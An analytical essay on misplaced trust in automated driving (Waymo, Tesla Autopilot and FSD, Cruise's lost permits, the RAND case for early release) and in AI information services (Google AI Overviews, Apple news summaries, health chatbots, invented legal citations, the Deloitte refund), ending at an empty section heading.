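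More recent incidents don't seem to have caused a lasting fall in support. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Waymo recalled its software over school buses, its taxis blocked streets during a San Francisco power cut, and one struck a child in Santa Monica. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were enthusiastic about driverless cars rose from 25% to 32%. Polls eight months apart could easily miss a dip that lasted a few weeks, and enthusiasm might have risen further without the incidents. But a single crash probably affects opinion less now than in 2018, when few people had anything else to judge the cars by.

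People who live where the taxis run also view them more favourably, even though local incidents happen on their own streets. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 people from around the time of the Santa Monica crash. In Waymo's service areas, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Familiarity may explain some of this gap, but Waymo may also have started in cities that were already friendlier to the technology.

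News coverage makes it hard to learn the cars' real record because a prevented crash is not an event journalists can report. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Nobody can say who was spared, so there is no victim to interview and no video to share, as there is when a crash happens.

Crashes by human drivers are too common to be news. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues point out that none of the other deaths got nearly as much attention as Herzberg's. They argue that coverage of crashes like hers makes driverless cars seem more dangerous because people judge a risk by how it makes them feel and how easily they can recall an example.

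Human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as driverless taxis. But if the news covered half of all injury crashes involving driverless taxis and one in 100 of those involving only human drivers, there would be about 34 stories about the taxis and 4 about human drivers for every 100 million miles each group drives. Someone who judged by the number of stories would think the taxis were eight or nine times as dangerous as human drivers.

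### Reasonable grounds for distrust

The clearest reason for doubt is that Waymo's record is too short to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and other American operators have published too little data to show even whether their cars injure fewer.

Outsiders also depend on companies for much of the data, and Cruise gave regulators an incomplete report of its worst crash, so there is good reason to want independent checks. But this doesn't justify believing that Waymo's cars are as dangerous as human drivers. For that to be true, Waymo would have to be hiding more than four out of five of its injury crashes, and the injured people, the police and insurers would know about many of those.

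Good performance in Phoenix may not carry over to a city with snow. Waymo planned to enter 11 new cities in 2026, and Kothari suggests that places such as Detroit and New York could be the real test. People there can reasonably wait for local results, which would come fairly quickly for injuries. A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would take under two months to cover the 800,000 injury-free miles needed to show it beats the human benchmark for Waymo's five cities. Showing the same for deaths would take decades or a much larger fleet.

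Faults that every car shares are harder to rule out. Human drivers don't all make the same mistake at once, but a mistake in a software update can affect thousands of cars simultaneously. Suppose each year there is a 1% chance of an update that kills 500 people before the company finds the fault. That is an average of five deaths a year, yet the fleet would have a 95% chance of going five years without such a disaster, and its crash statistics would look excellent until the fault appeared. Companies can reduce this risk by testing each update on a few cars first, and they can correct a fault in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

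The San Francisco power cut in December 2025 showed how many cars in a fleet can fail at once. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat such junctions as four-way stops and sometimes to ask a remote worker for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the workers could answer them, so cars stopped with their hazard lights on, several at the same junctions. Nobody was hurt, and the cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions. But a cautious design can block a street when many cars follow it at once, and ambulances and fire engines particularly need clear roads during a blackout.

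### Objections that better crash data would not answer

Many people who object to driverless cars worry about jobs and inequality as well as crashes. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed a late-2021 survey of 4,631 American adults, in which 85% expected drivers and delivery workers to lose their jobs if the cars became widespread, and about 46% thought the gap between rich and poor would widen (reported in HealthDay, 2026). These concerns could grow if the cars get safer, because companies would then replace more drivers.

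Another objection to driverless taxis is that they add to traffic while driving empty to their next passenger, however safely they drive.

People may also want to know who will be held responsible for a death. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), 396 participants judged crashes in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian. When the car was fully autonomous, they put a lot of blame on the manufacturer and the government and little on the person using it. A court can ban a reckless motorist from driving, but people can't learn from a low crash rate what would happen to a company whose software drove dangerously.

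Driverless cars also have advantages unrelated to crashes, such as removing the risk of harassment or assault by a human driver. In the survey that Kothari describes, 56% of women in Waymo's service areas were more concerned about the safety of the technology than about that risk, but a large minority were not.

Safety still seems to matter most to people who don't want to ride in driverless cars. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew poll in which 42% of them gave lack of trust as their reason and 30% gave safety, while only 9% said they enjoyed driving. The poll is old, and "lack of trust" could mean distrust of the company as well as the car. But it suggests that better evidence about crashes could answer many people's objections, if they heard and believed it.

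### Does the public demand perfection?

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that people expect machines to be flawless while accepting deaths from human driving as a normal part of travel. He blames this partly on drivers' belief that they are better than average, which leads them to compare the cars with an idealised version of themselves. In his view, this double standard slows the adoption of safer cars, so more people die. He argues that the industry therefore has to make its cars feel safe as well as be safe, and he thinks it could learn from healthcare, which has spent 30 years on the same problem.

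There is good evidence for a double standard. Judges rated identical injuries differently, and people demanded more safety from a driverless taxi than from a human taxi driver. But most people demand far less than perfection. Participants in China and South Korea wanted the cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, and Americans wanted them to be safer than about four out of five drivers. There is only weak evidence that people distrust driverless cars because they overrate their own driving. Correcting their self-ratings did not lower what they demanded of the cars, and most Americans think that even an average driver is safer than a driverless car.

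Slotkin points out that the San Francisco power cut made the news, while the roughly 115 deaths on American roads on an average day do not. This is a fair criticism of the coverage but poor evidence about the cars' safety. Waymo's taxis drove about 550,000 miles a day in the spring of 2026. At that daily mileage, human drivers would cause about one death every five and a half months, so a day without a death is normal for any fleet of that size. The injury rates support his case much better. He acknowledges that his figures come from Waymo, and adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

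His concern about delay also has some support. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND report in which Kalra and Groves estimated that introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The estimate assumes that people would use the cars and that early use would help companies improve them. It is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but not against asking an operator to publish its mileage, or to test its cars in snow before carrying passengers in those conditions.

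## How has misplaced trust shaped the deployment of automated driving?

Google stopped developing automated driving that a human must supervise because the people testing it trusted the car too much. Tesla sold such a system to the public and has since faced recalls, federal investigations and a $243 million verdict over a crash in which the driver had stopped watching the road. Distrust has also shaped deployment, helping to keep driverless taxis out of some American cities. Cruise lost its California permits after regulators concluded that it had misled them about a crash.

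### Why Google gave up supervised driving

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent self-steering Lexus cars to employees who didn't work on the project, for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were filming them. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that everyone found the commute less tiring, and one woman now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner, but that people stopped watching the road. One man turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

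Google had seen motorway driving as a quick way onto the market but dropped its autopilot feature after a test user fell asleep behind the wheel, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. The car was travelling at about 55 miles per hour, Business Insider reports. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, called the test footage "pretty scary" and said that drivers who had lost track of their surroundings found it hard to take over.

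Google's explanation was that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work. The company considered features to keep drivers engaged, but research on how long people take to resume driving discouraged it. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and in another, some took up to 17. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 500 metres in 17 seconds. Google concluded that keeping a bored driver attentive was probably as hard as making a car that needed no driver. It also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

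The test was weak as an experiment because it had no comparison group, and Google didn't publish the number of volunteers or how often they looked away. Later studies that followed drivers for a month found the same decline in attention, so the conclusion has held up well. The decision also meant a long wait, because Waymo didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020.

### Why Tesla didn't wait

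Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as a software update to cars it had already sold. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016) that Autopilot was already significantly safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", so it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or lawsuits. A large fleet would also gather experience. Musk expected regulators to want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved true self-driving. Tesla's fleet was covering 3 million miles a day, and at that rate would need five and a half years to reach the total.

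Musk wrote that Tesla called Autopilot "beta", a word for unfinished software, partly to reduce complacency among drivers. He said the company would remove the label once the system was about ten times as safe as the average American vehicle.

Little evidence supported the safety claim. Musk noted that Americans had one road death every 89 million miles and that Autopilot would soon have driven twice that distance. Average drivers would be expected to have two deaths over that distance, and one American was known to have died while using Autopilot. But a system exactly as deadly as the average driver would have one death or none 41% of the time. Drivers also used Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. And the qualifier "when used correctly" excludes people who use Autopilot badly, who are the most likely to crash.

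In October 2020, Tesla extended its driving software to city streets with "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which it first released to selected owners. By the end of 2022, any buyer in North America could use it. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise.

Tesla has since also begun to run cars without drivers. On 3 September 2026 it put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. That day NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A month later the agency took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate.

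### Federal investigations of Tesla

NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot for nearly three years and reviewed 956 crashes. In about half, it lacked the data to judge, blamed another vehicle, or found that Autopilot was off or irrelevant. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the rest into three groups. In 211 crashes, an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In 145, the Tesla lost grip, for instance on a wet surface, and left the road. In 111, drivers had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, so some may have thought the car was still steering.

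In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA blamed crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot on a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched its steering off if they persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Competing systems let drivers steer and then resumed. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

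Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings through a software update. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That percentage doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the update was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

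The agency has also been investigating FSD since October 2025, over reports that cars using it had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reported that the investigation covered 58 incidents and 2.9 million cars.

Another inquiry concerns glare, fog and dust, which can blind the cameras that FSD relies on. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA lists nine crashes and suggests that the drivers may not have known that the system's vision was impaired or that they had to step in. If so, a driver whose trust was right for a clear road would have trusted the car too much in fog, with no warning that anything had changed. Just Auto reports that, according to Tesla's analysis, a software update might have affected three of the incidents if it had been installed.

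A driver-assistance system can be on during a crash without having caused it. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that driver assistance had been in use. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

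Outsiders often can't make that distinction. Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal records of such crashes are redacted. Missing data can also make Tesla's cars look safer than they are. Senator Markey's office complained to NHTSA in June 2026 that the company's safety figures may miss some of the worst crashes, because a crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. NHTSA had already found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link never reported to the company.

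### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. As he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

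In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

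Tesla argues that it should not have to pay for what a distracted driver did. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla also objected that Musk's public statements about Autopilot, which were used at the trial, had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending.

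The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla, asking the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. If the court used Tesla's $42.6 million share as the base, the limit would be $127.8 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. The attorneys general mainly argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovations that benefit society. This argument supports reducing the award more strongly than it supports freeing Tesla of all liability, because a company that profits from a system can usually improve its attention checks more easily than bystanders can avoid the cars.

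### What companies may call their systems

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed, and in December 2025 the department adopted the finding. It threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless the company changed its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension in February 2026.

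Tesla said that not one customer had come forward in the case to complain, but drivers who overestimate a system have no reason to complain until it fails. Musk gave a better defence of the name when he explained that Tesla took it from aircraft autopilots, which pilots also have to supervise. Pilots train for that task, though, and nearly half of the American drivers in the IIHS survey thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot".

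Buyers have also sued over what they call false promises that their cars would drive themselves. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla has asked an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that nothing proves they all saw the disputed statement on its website.

In March 2025, three students died in China when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a motorway barrier seconds after the driver took over from its driver-assistance system. The next month, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to advertise such systems with terms like "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". It also restricted their testing of new driving features on customers through software updates, a practice that had been central to Tesla's strategy.

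Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, it will be an offence to use certain protected terms for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. A separate offence covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, so a company can't avoid the law by inventing a new name. The government must list the protected terms in regulations and began consulting on them in June 2025. It planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

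These rules are all based on the assumption that better names will make drivers more attentive, but nobody has shown that changing a name prevents crashes.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in the city hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi, which braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over. As it tried to do so, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

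Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV said the video they showed ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those in the meetings did not mention it because they were relying on the video to show it.

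On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and it paid a further $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted to filing a false report.

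General Motors ended the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market, so the crash may not have been the only cause.

The crash was weak evidence of how often Cruise's cars would hurt people, though Chen and Shladover found that the cars crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers. The omissions were much stronger evidence that regulators couldn't rely on the company's reports, which they needed to judge everything else. The reaction was therefore not simply panic over one accident, and California did not turn against driverless cars in general. In March 2024 it let Waymo expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula.

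### Does waiting for safer cars cost lives?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for automated cars to be nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. In 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how fast people adopt them, they compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most of them. In one pair of scenarios from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), releasing the cars in 2020 saves 1.1 million American lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 saves 580,000.

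A simpler example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving. Then

lives saved per year = 40,000 × automated share of driving × reduction in the death rate.

| Decade | Early release | Lives saved | Late release | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of driving, 10% safer | 4,000 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 40% of driving, 50% safer | 80,000 | None | 0 |
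| 3 | 80% of driving, 90% safer | 288,000 | 40% of driving, 90% safer | 144,000 |
| Total | | 372,000 | | 144,000 |

Early release saves 228,000 more lives than waiting, nearly all of them after the first decade, because the cars are already common by the time they become very safe. Kalra and Groves also assume that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. If a small test fleet could make the cars 90% safer by the start of the second decade, a company could release them then. Early release would then save only 4,000 more lives, all in the first decade, provided that people adopted the cars at the same pace either way. Waymo's record makes this more plausible than it was in 2017, since the company cut injury crashes by about 82% with only a few thousand cars.

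Early crashes could also set the technology back. In the first decade of the example, automated cars would be involved in 3,600 deaths a year, where human drivers covering the same distance would have had 4,000. The public would see the 3,600 deaths and not the 400 people saved. Suppose a backlash takes the cars off the road for the whole second decade, and in the third they only reach the level that the table gives for the second. Early release would then save 84,000 lives, fewer than the 144,000 from waiting. On these numbers, early release is still the better bet unless the chance of such a backlash is above 79%. Kalra takes the danger seriously. She told RAND that the right answer probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Her husband had worked on Google's driverless cars and co-founded a robotics company that developed automated vehicles, though RAND says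 this had no influence on the work.)

Another objection is that some of the risk falls on people who never chose it. A drop in total deaths can hide a rise in deaths among them. Suppose that of those 4,000 deaths, 3,000 were of people in vehicles and 1,000 of people on foot or on bicycles. Cars that cut the first figure by 20% and raised the second by 20% would meet the 10% standard while killing 200 more bystanders a year. Pedestrians haven't consented to the risk from human drivers either, so it is unreasonable to demand that new cars pose no risk to them, but reasonable to demand that the cars not increase that risk. Waymo's cars easily pass that test for injuries. Driver assistance is harder to defend because its safety depends on the driver, and bystanders such as Benavides Leon and Angulo have no say in who that is.

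Musk's argument for releasing Autopilot resembles Kalra and Groves's, but theirs depends on the cars being safer than human drivers in actual use. Britain's Act sets a stricter standard, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

### Where officials have blocked or delayed driverless taxis

In August 2025 New York City began letting Waymo test up to eight cars with a trained employee behind the wheel. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing driverless taxis elsewhere in the state. Taxi drivers campaigned against the plan, and she withdrew it in February. Her office said it lacked support in the legislature.

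In Boston, city councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every automated car and to study the effects on jobs and traffic before any commercial service began. The study would answer useful questions about a snowy city with an unusual street plan, but the case for a permanent operator is much weaker. People are bad at the monotonous job of watching a car that hardly ever needs help, and paying them to do it would remove most of the financial reason for running the service.

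In October 2025, a driverless Waymo killed KitKat, a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. City supervisor Jackie Fielder responded by calling for a state law that would let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars, arguing that people can hold a human driver to account. Her point about accountability doesn't depend on the crash rate, and one cat's death is not evidence that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

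Other officials have allowed automated cars in stages. San Francisco's airport gave Waymo a permit in September 2025 that began with employees behind the wheel and only later allowed paying passengers. Texas, which had barred its cities from making their own rules, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorisation before running cars without a driver. The state can suspend that authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

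By a rough estimate, an official who keeps the taxis out for a year to study snow or jobs is accepting dozens of extra injury crashes, but probably not many deaths. A fleet of 500, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover about 27 million miles a year. If Waymo's results carried over to the new city and every mile replaced one by a human driver, there would be about 85 fewer injury crashes a year. Human drivers would have 0.6 fatal crashes over the same distance at the rate in the IIHS study, so even a perfect fleet would prevent less than one a year.

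Some caution about automated driving has proved justified. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while children were getting on and off buses, because the cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo declined and relied on a software fix. CBT News reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, after finding that most of the incidents had happened since Waymo completed it.

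## How has misplaced trust shaped the deployment of AI in information services?

Companies that put AI into search engines, phones and health apps have usually released it first and withdrawn parts of it after outsiders found errors. Google has withdrawn some of its search summaries this way, and Apple suspended its news summaries after they attributed false stories to the BBC. Lawyers have filed AI output without checking it, and consultants have sold it unchecked. Courts and clients have caught some of them. Nobody knows how much harm the uncaught errors do.

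### No permit and no crash reports

Cruise needed permits to operate in California, so the state could suspend them. A company that adds AI summaries to its search engine in the United States doesn't need a permit. It also doesn't have to report errors to a regulator or publish a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. It usually adds a warning that AI can make mistakes and leaves readers to catch them.

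Harm from a wrong answer is harder to trace than harm from a crash. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors didn't learn that he had used ChatGPT until they had treated him for days, and they never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish what it had advised. Regulators can collect reports of harm from drugs and look for patterns, but no such system exists for chatbots.

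Some of this lighter treatment is reasonable. Newspapers and medical websites don't need permits either, and readers can check an answer before acting on it, an option pedestrians don't have with a car's software. But this argument is weaker for AI summaries shown above search results to people who didn't ask for them.

### Google's search summaries

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of summaries that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza or answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" In its blog post *AI Overviews*, Google called many of the screenshots fake but admitted that these two were real. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. Hardly anyone had asked about eating rocks before, and one of the only web pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological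 software company had republished.

Google had tested the feature before launch by trying to provoke errors, checking typical queries and running it on a share of real searches. The tests did not cover the strange questions that millions of users soon asked. Google then made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts.

Google reported that AI Overviews were about as accurate as its older "featured snippets", which are extracts from web pages, but didn't publish a figure for either. It said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview produced a violation of its content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene content rather than errors in general, so a wrong tax deadline would probably not count. It also counts each query once, however many people search for it.

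The fixes were also incomplete. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation in mid-June. Google expanded AI Overviews anyway, to six more countries that August and to more than 100 in October. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the feature had over 2 billion monthly users by August 2026. If each user saw one summary a month and 1% of summaries contained a serious error, 20 million people a month would see one of those errors.

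In January 2026 Google removed its AI overviews for two questions about the normal range for liver blood tests, after the *Guardian* reported that they were misleading. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) says the answers listed numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease could have mistaken an abnormal result for a normal one and delayed seeing a doctor. Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that many were not inaccurate. Both claims may be true, since a range that is correct for one group can mislead a reader from another.

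Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. TechSpot warned that rephrasing the questions could still bring up misleading overviews. In 2024 Google had said that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but it appears to have done so here, at least at first.

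*Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Google was allowing advertisements for certain pharmaceutical products inside AI Overviews. This gives Google a financial reason to keep showing summaries on medical searches. A week later, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that some summaries on desktop computers no longer carried the "AI Overview" label. Readers can't allow for AI errors if they don't know that AI wrote the text.

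### Apple's news summaries

Apple scaled back its AI summaries more than Google did. Its iPhones used AI to condense several notifications from a news app into one line. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary, shown under its name, containing the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. In January 2025 another summary included the winner of the world darts championship before the final had taken place.

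Apple at first planned only to make it clearer when AI had written a notification. On 16 January 2025, it suspended its AI summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its software. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning.

These errors were especially misleading because readers had good reason to trust the BBC and couldn't tell from the false headline that the BBC hadn't written it. The errors also harmed the BBC, which had lawyers, a large audience and the ability to show exactly what it had published, unlike a patient who gets a misleading range for a liver test. Apple probably also found it easier to drop its news summaries because it could do so without damaging its main business, whereas Google had made AI summaries central to its search engine.

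### Health features in AI assistants

Google's rivals launched products for health questions in the same fortnight that Google removed its liver summaries. OpenAI said that about a quarter of its 800 million regular users asked ChatGPT something about health each week, and more than 40 million did so every day. A few days later it launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, wellness apps and wearable devices. Anthropic then announced tools that let Claude summarise a patient's lab results and health records.

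OpenAI says that its product is not for diagnosis or treatment. But many people turn to chatbots because they can't see a doctor, and they presumably use an explanation of their symptoms to decide whether to seek treatment. DeVerna and colleagues point out that AI tools for hospitals enter a system that already has licensing, malpractice law and ethical review, while consumer chatbots answer similar questions outside that system.

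The launches are easier to defend if the same people would otherwise ask an ordinary chatbot without access to their medical history, because a product that can use their records may well give better advice. A *Nature* study covered by Diaz (2026) in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* offers some evidence for this. A Google health agent beat the company's general Gemini model at personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. In Britain, 115 health organisations signed an open letter raising concerns about possible misinformation in AI-generated health information, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*.

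### Invented citations in court

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, was the first famous example of professionals missing AI errors they were expected to catch. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge penalised them for standing by the invented cases as well as for the original mistake.

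Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI invented material. It held 206 cases in July 2025, when he told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were many more. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). These people are less likely than lawyers to know how to look up a case, and many can't afford a lawyer.

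The number of new cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. By late November he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. A drop that steep is probably due in part to cases he hasn't found yet.

These counts can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because

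cases caught = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those caught.

Charlotin's database can grow faster even as AI-assisted filings become less likely to contain an invented case. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts catch half of these. The database grows by 50. If they file 40,000 the next year, the share falls to 0.5%, and courts still catch half, the database grows by 100. A falling count is just as ambiguous, since judges may tire of writing about the problem, or subtler errors that are harder to catch may replace invented cases. Charlotin says that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

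Even within one country, the number of court cases affected by AI problems depends on the definition. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases affected by undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in published judgments from England and Wales in 2026, according to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A separate tracker of British cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

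Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can check all the references, not only those that somebody challenged. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 alone cite works that don't exist. That is about one in 755 of all the references in the audit, and the share for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covers earlier years. Neither share is an error rate for AI, since people wrote many of the references without it. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of the invented references.

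Lawyers can now rely on AI without intending to. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* story reporting that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. The output of specialist tools also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%.

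### The Deloitte refund

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars. The report was about the government's system for penalising welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

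The department said that the report's findings and recommendations hadn't changed. If that is true, the department had paid for references that did nothing to support the conclusions, or nobody had checked whether they did. Rudge found the errors because he knew the field and recognised the names of colleagues who had never written the works attributed to them. In a report on a subject with fewer specialists, such errors might have gone unnoticed.

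The practice continued at large firms after the refund. In June 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported invented material in a KPMG report on AI (Hale, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, 2026).

### Who pays for a wrong answer

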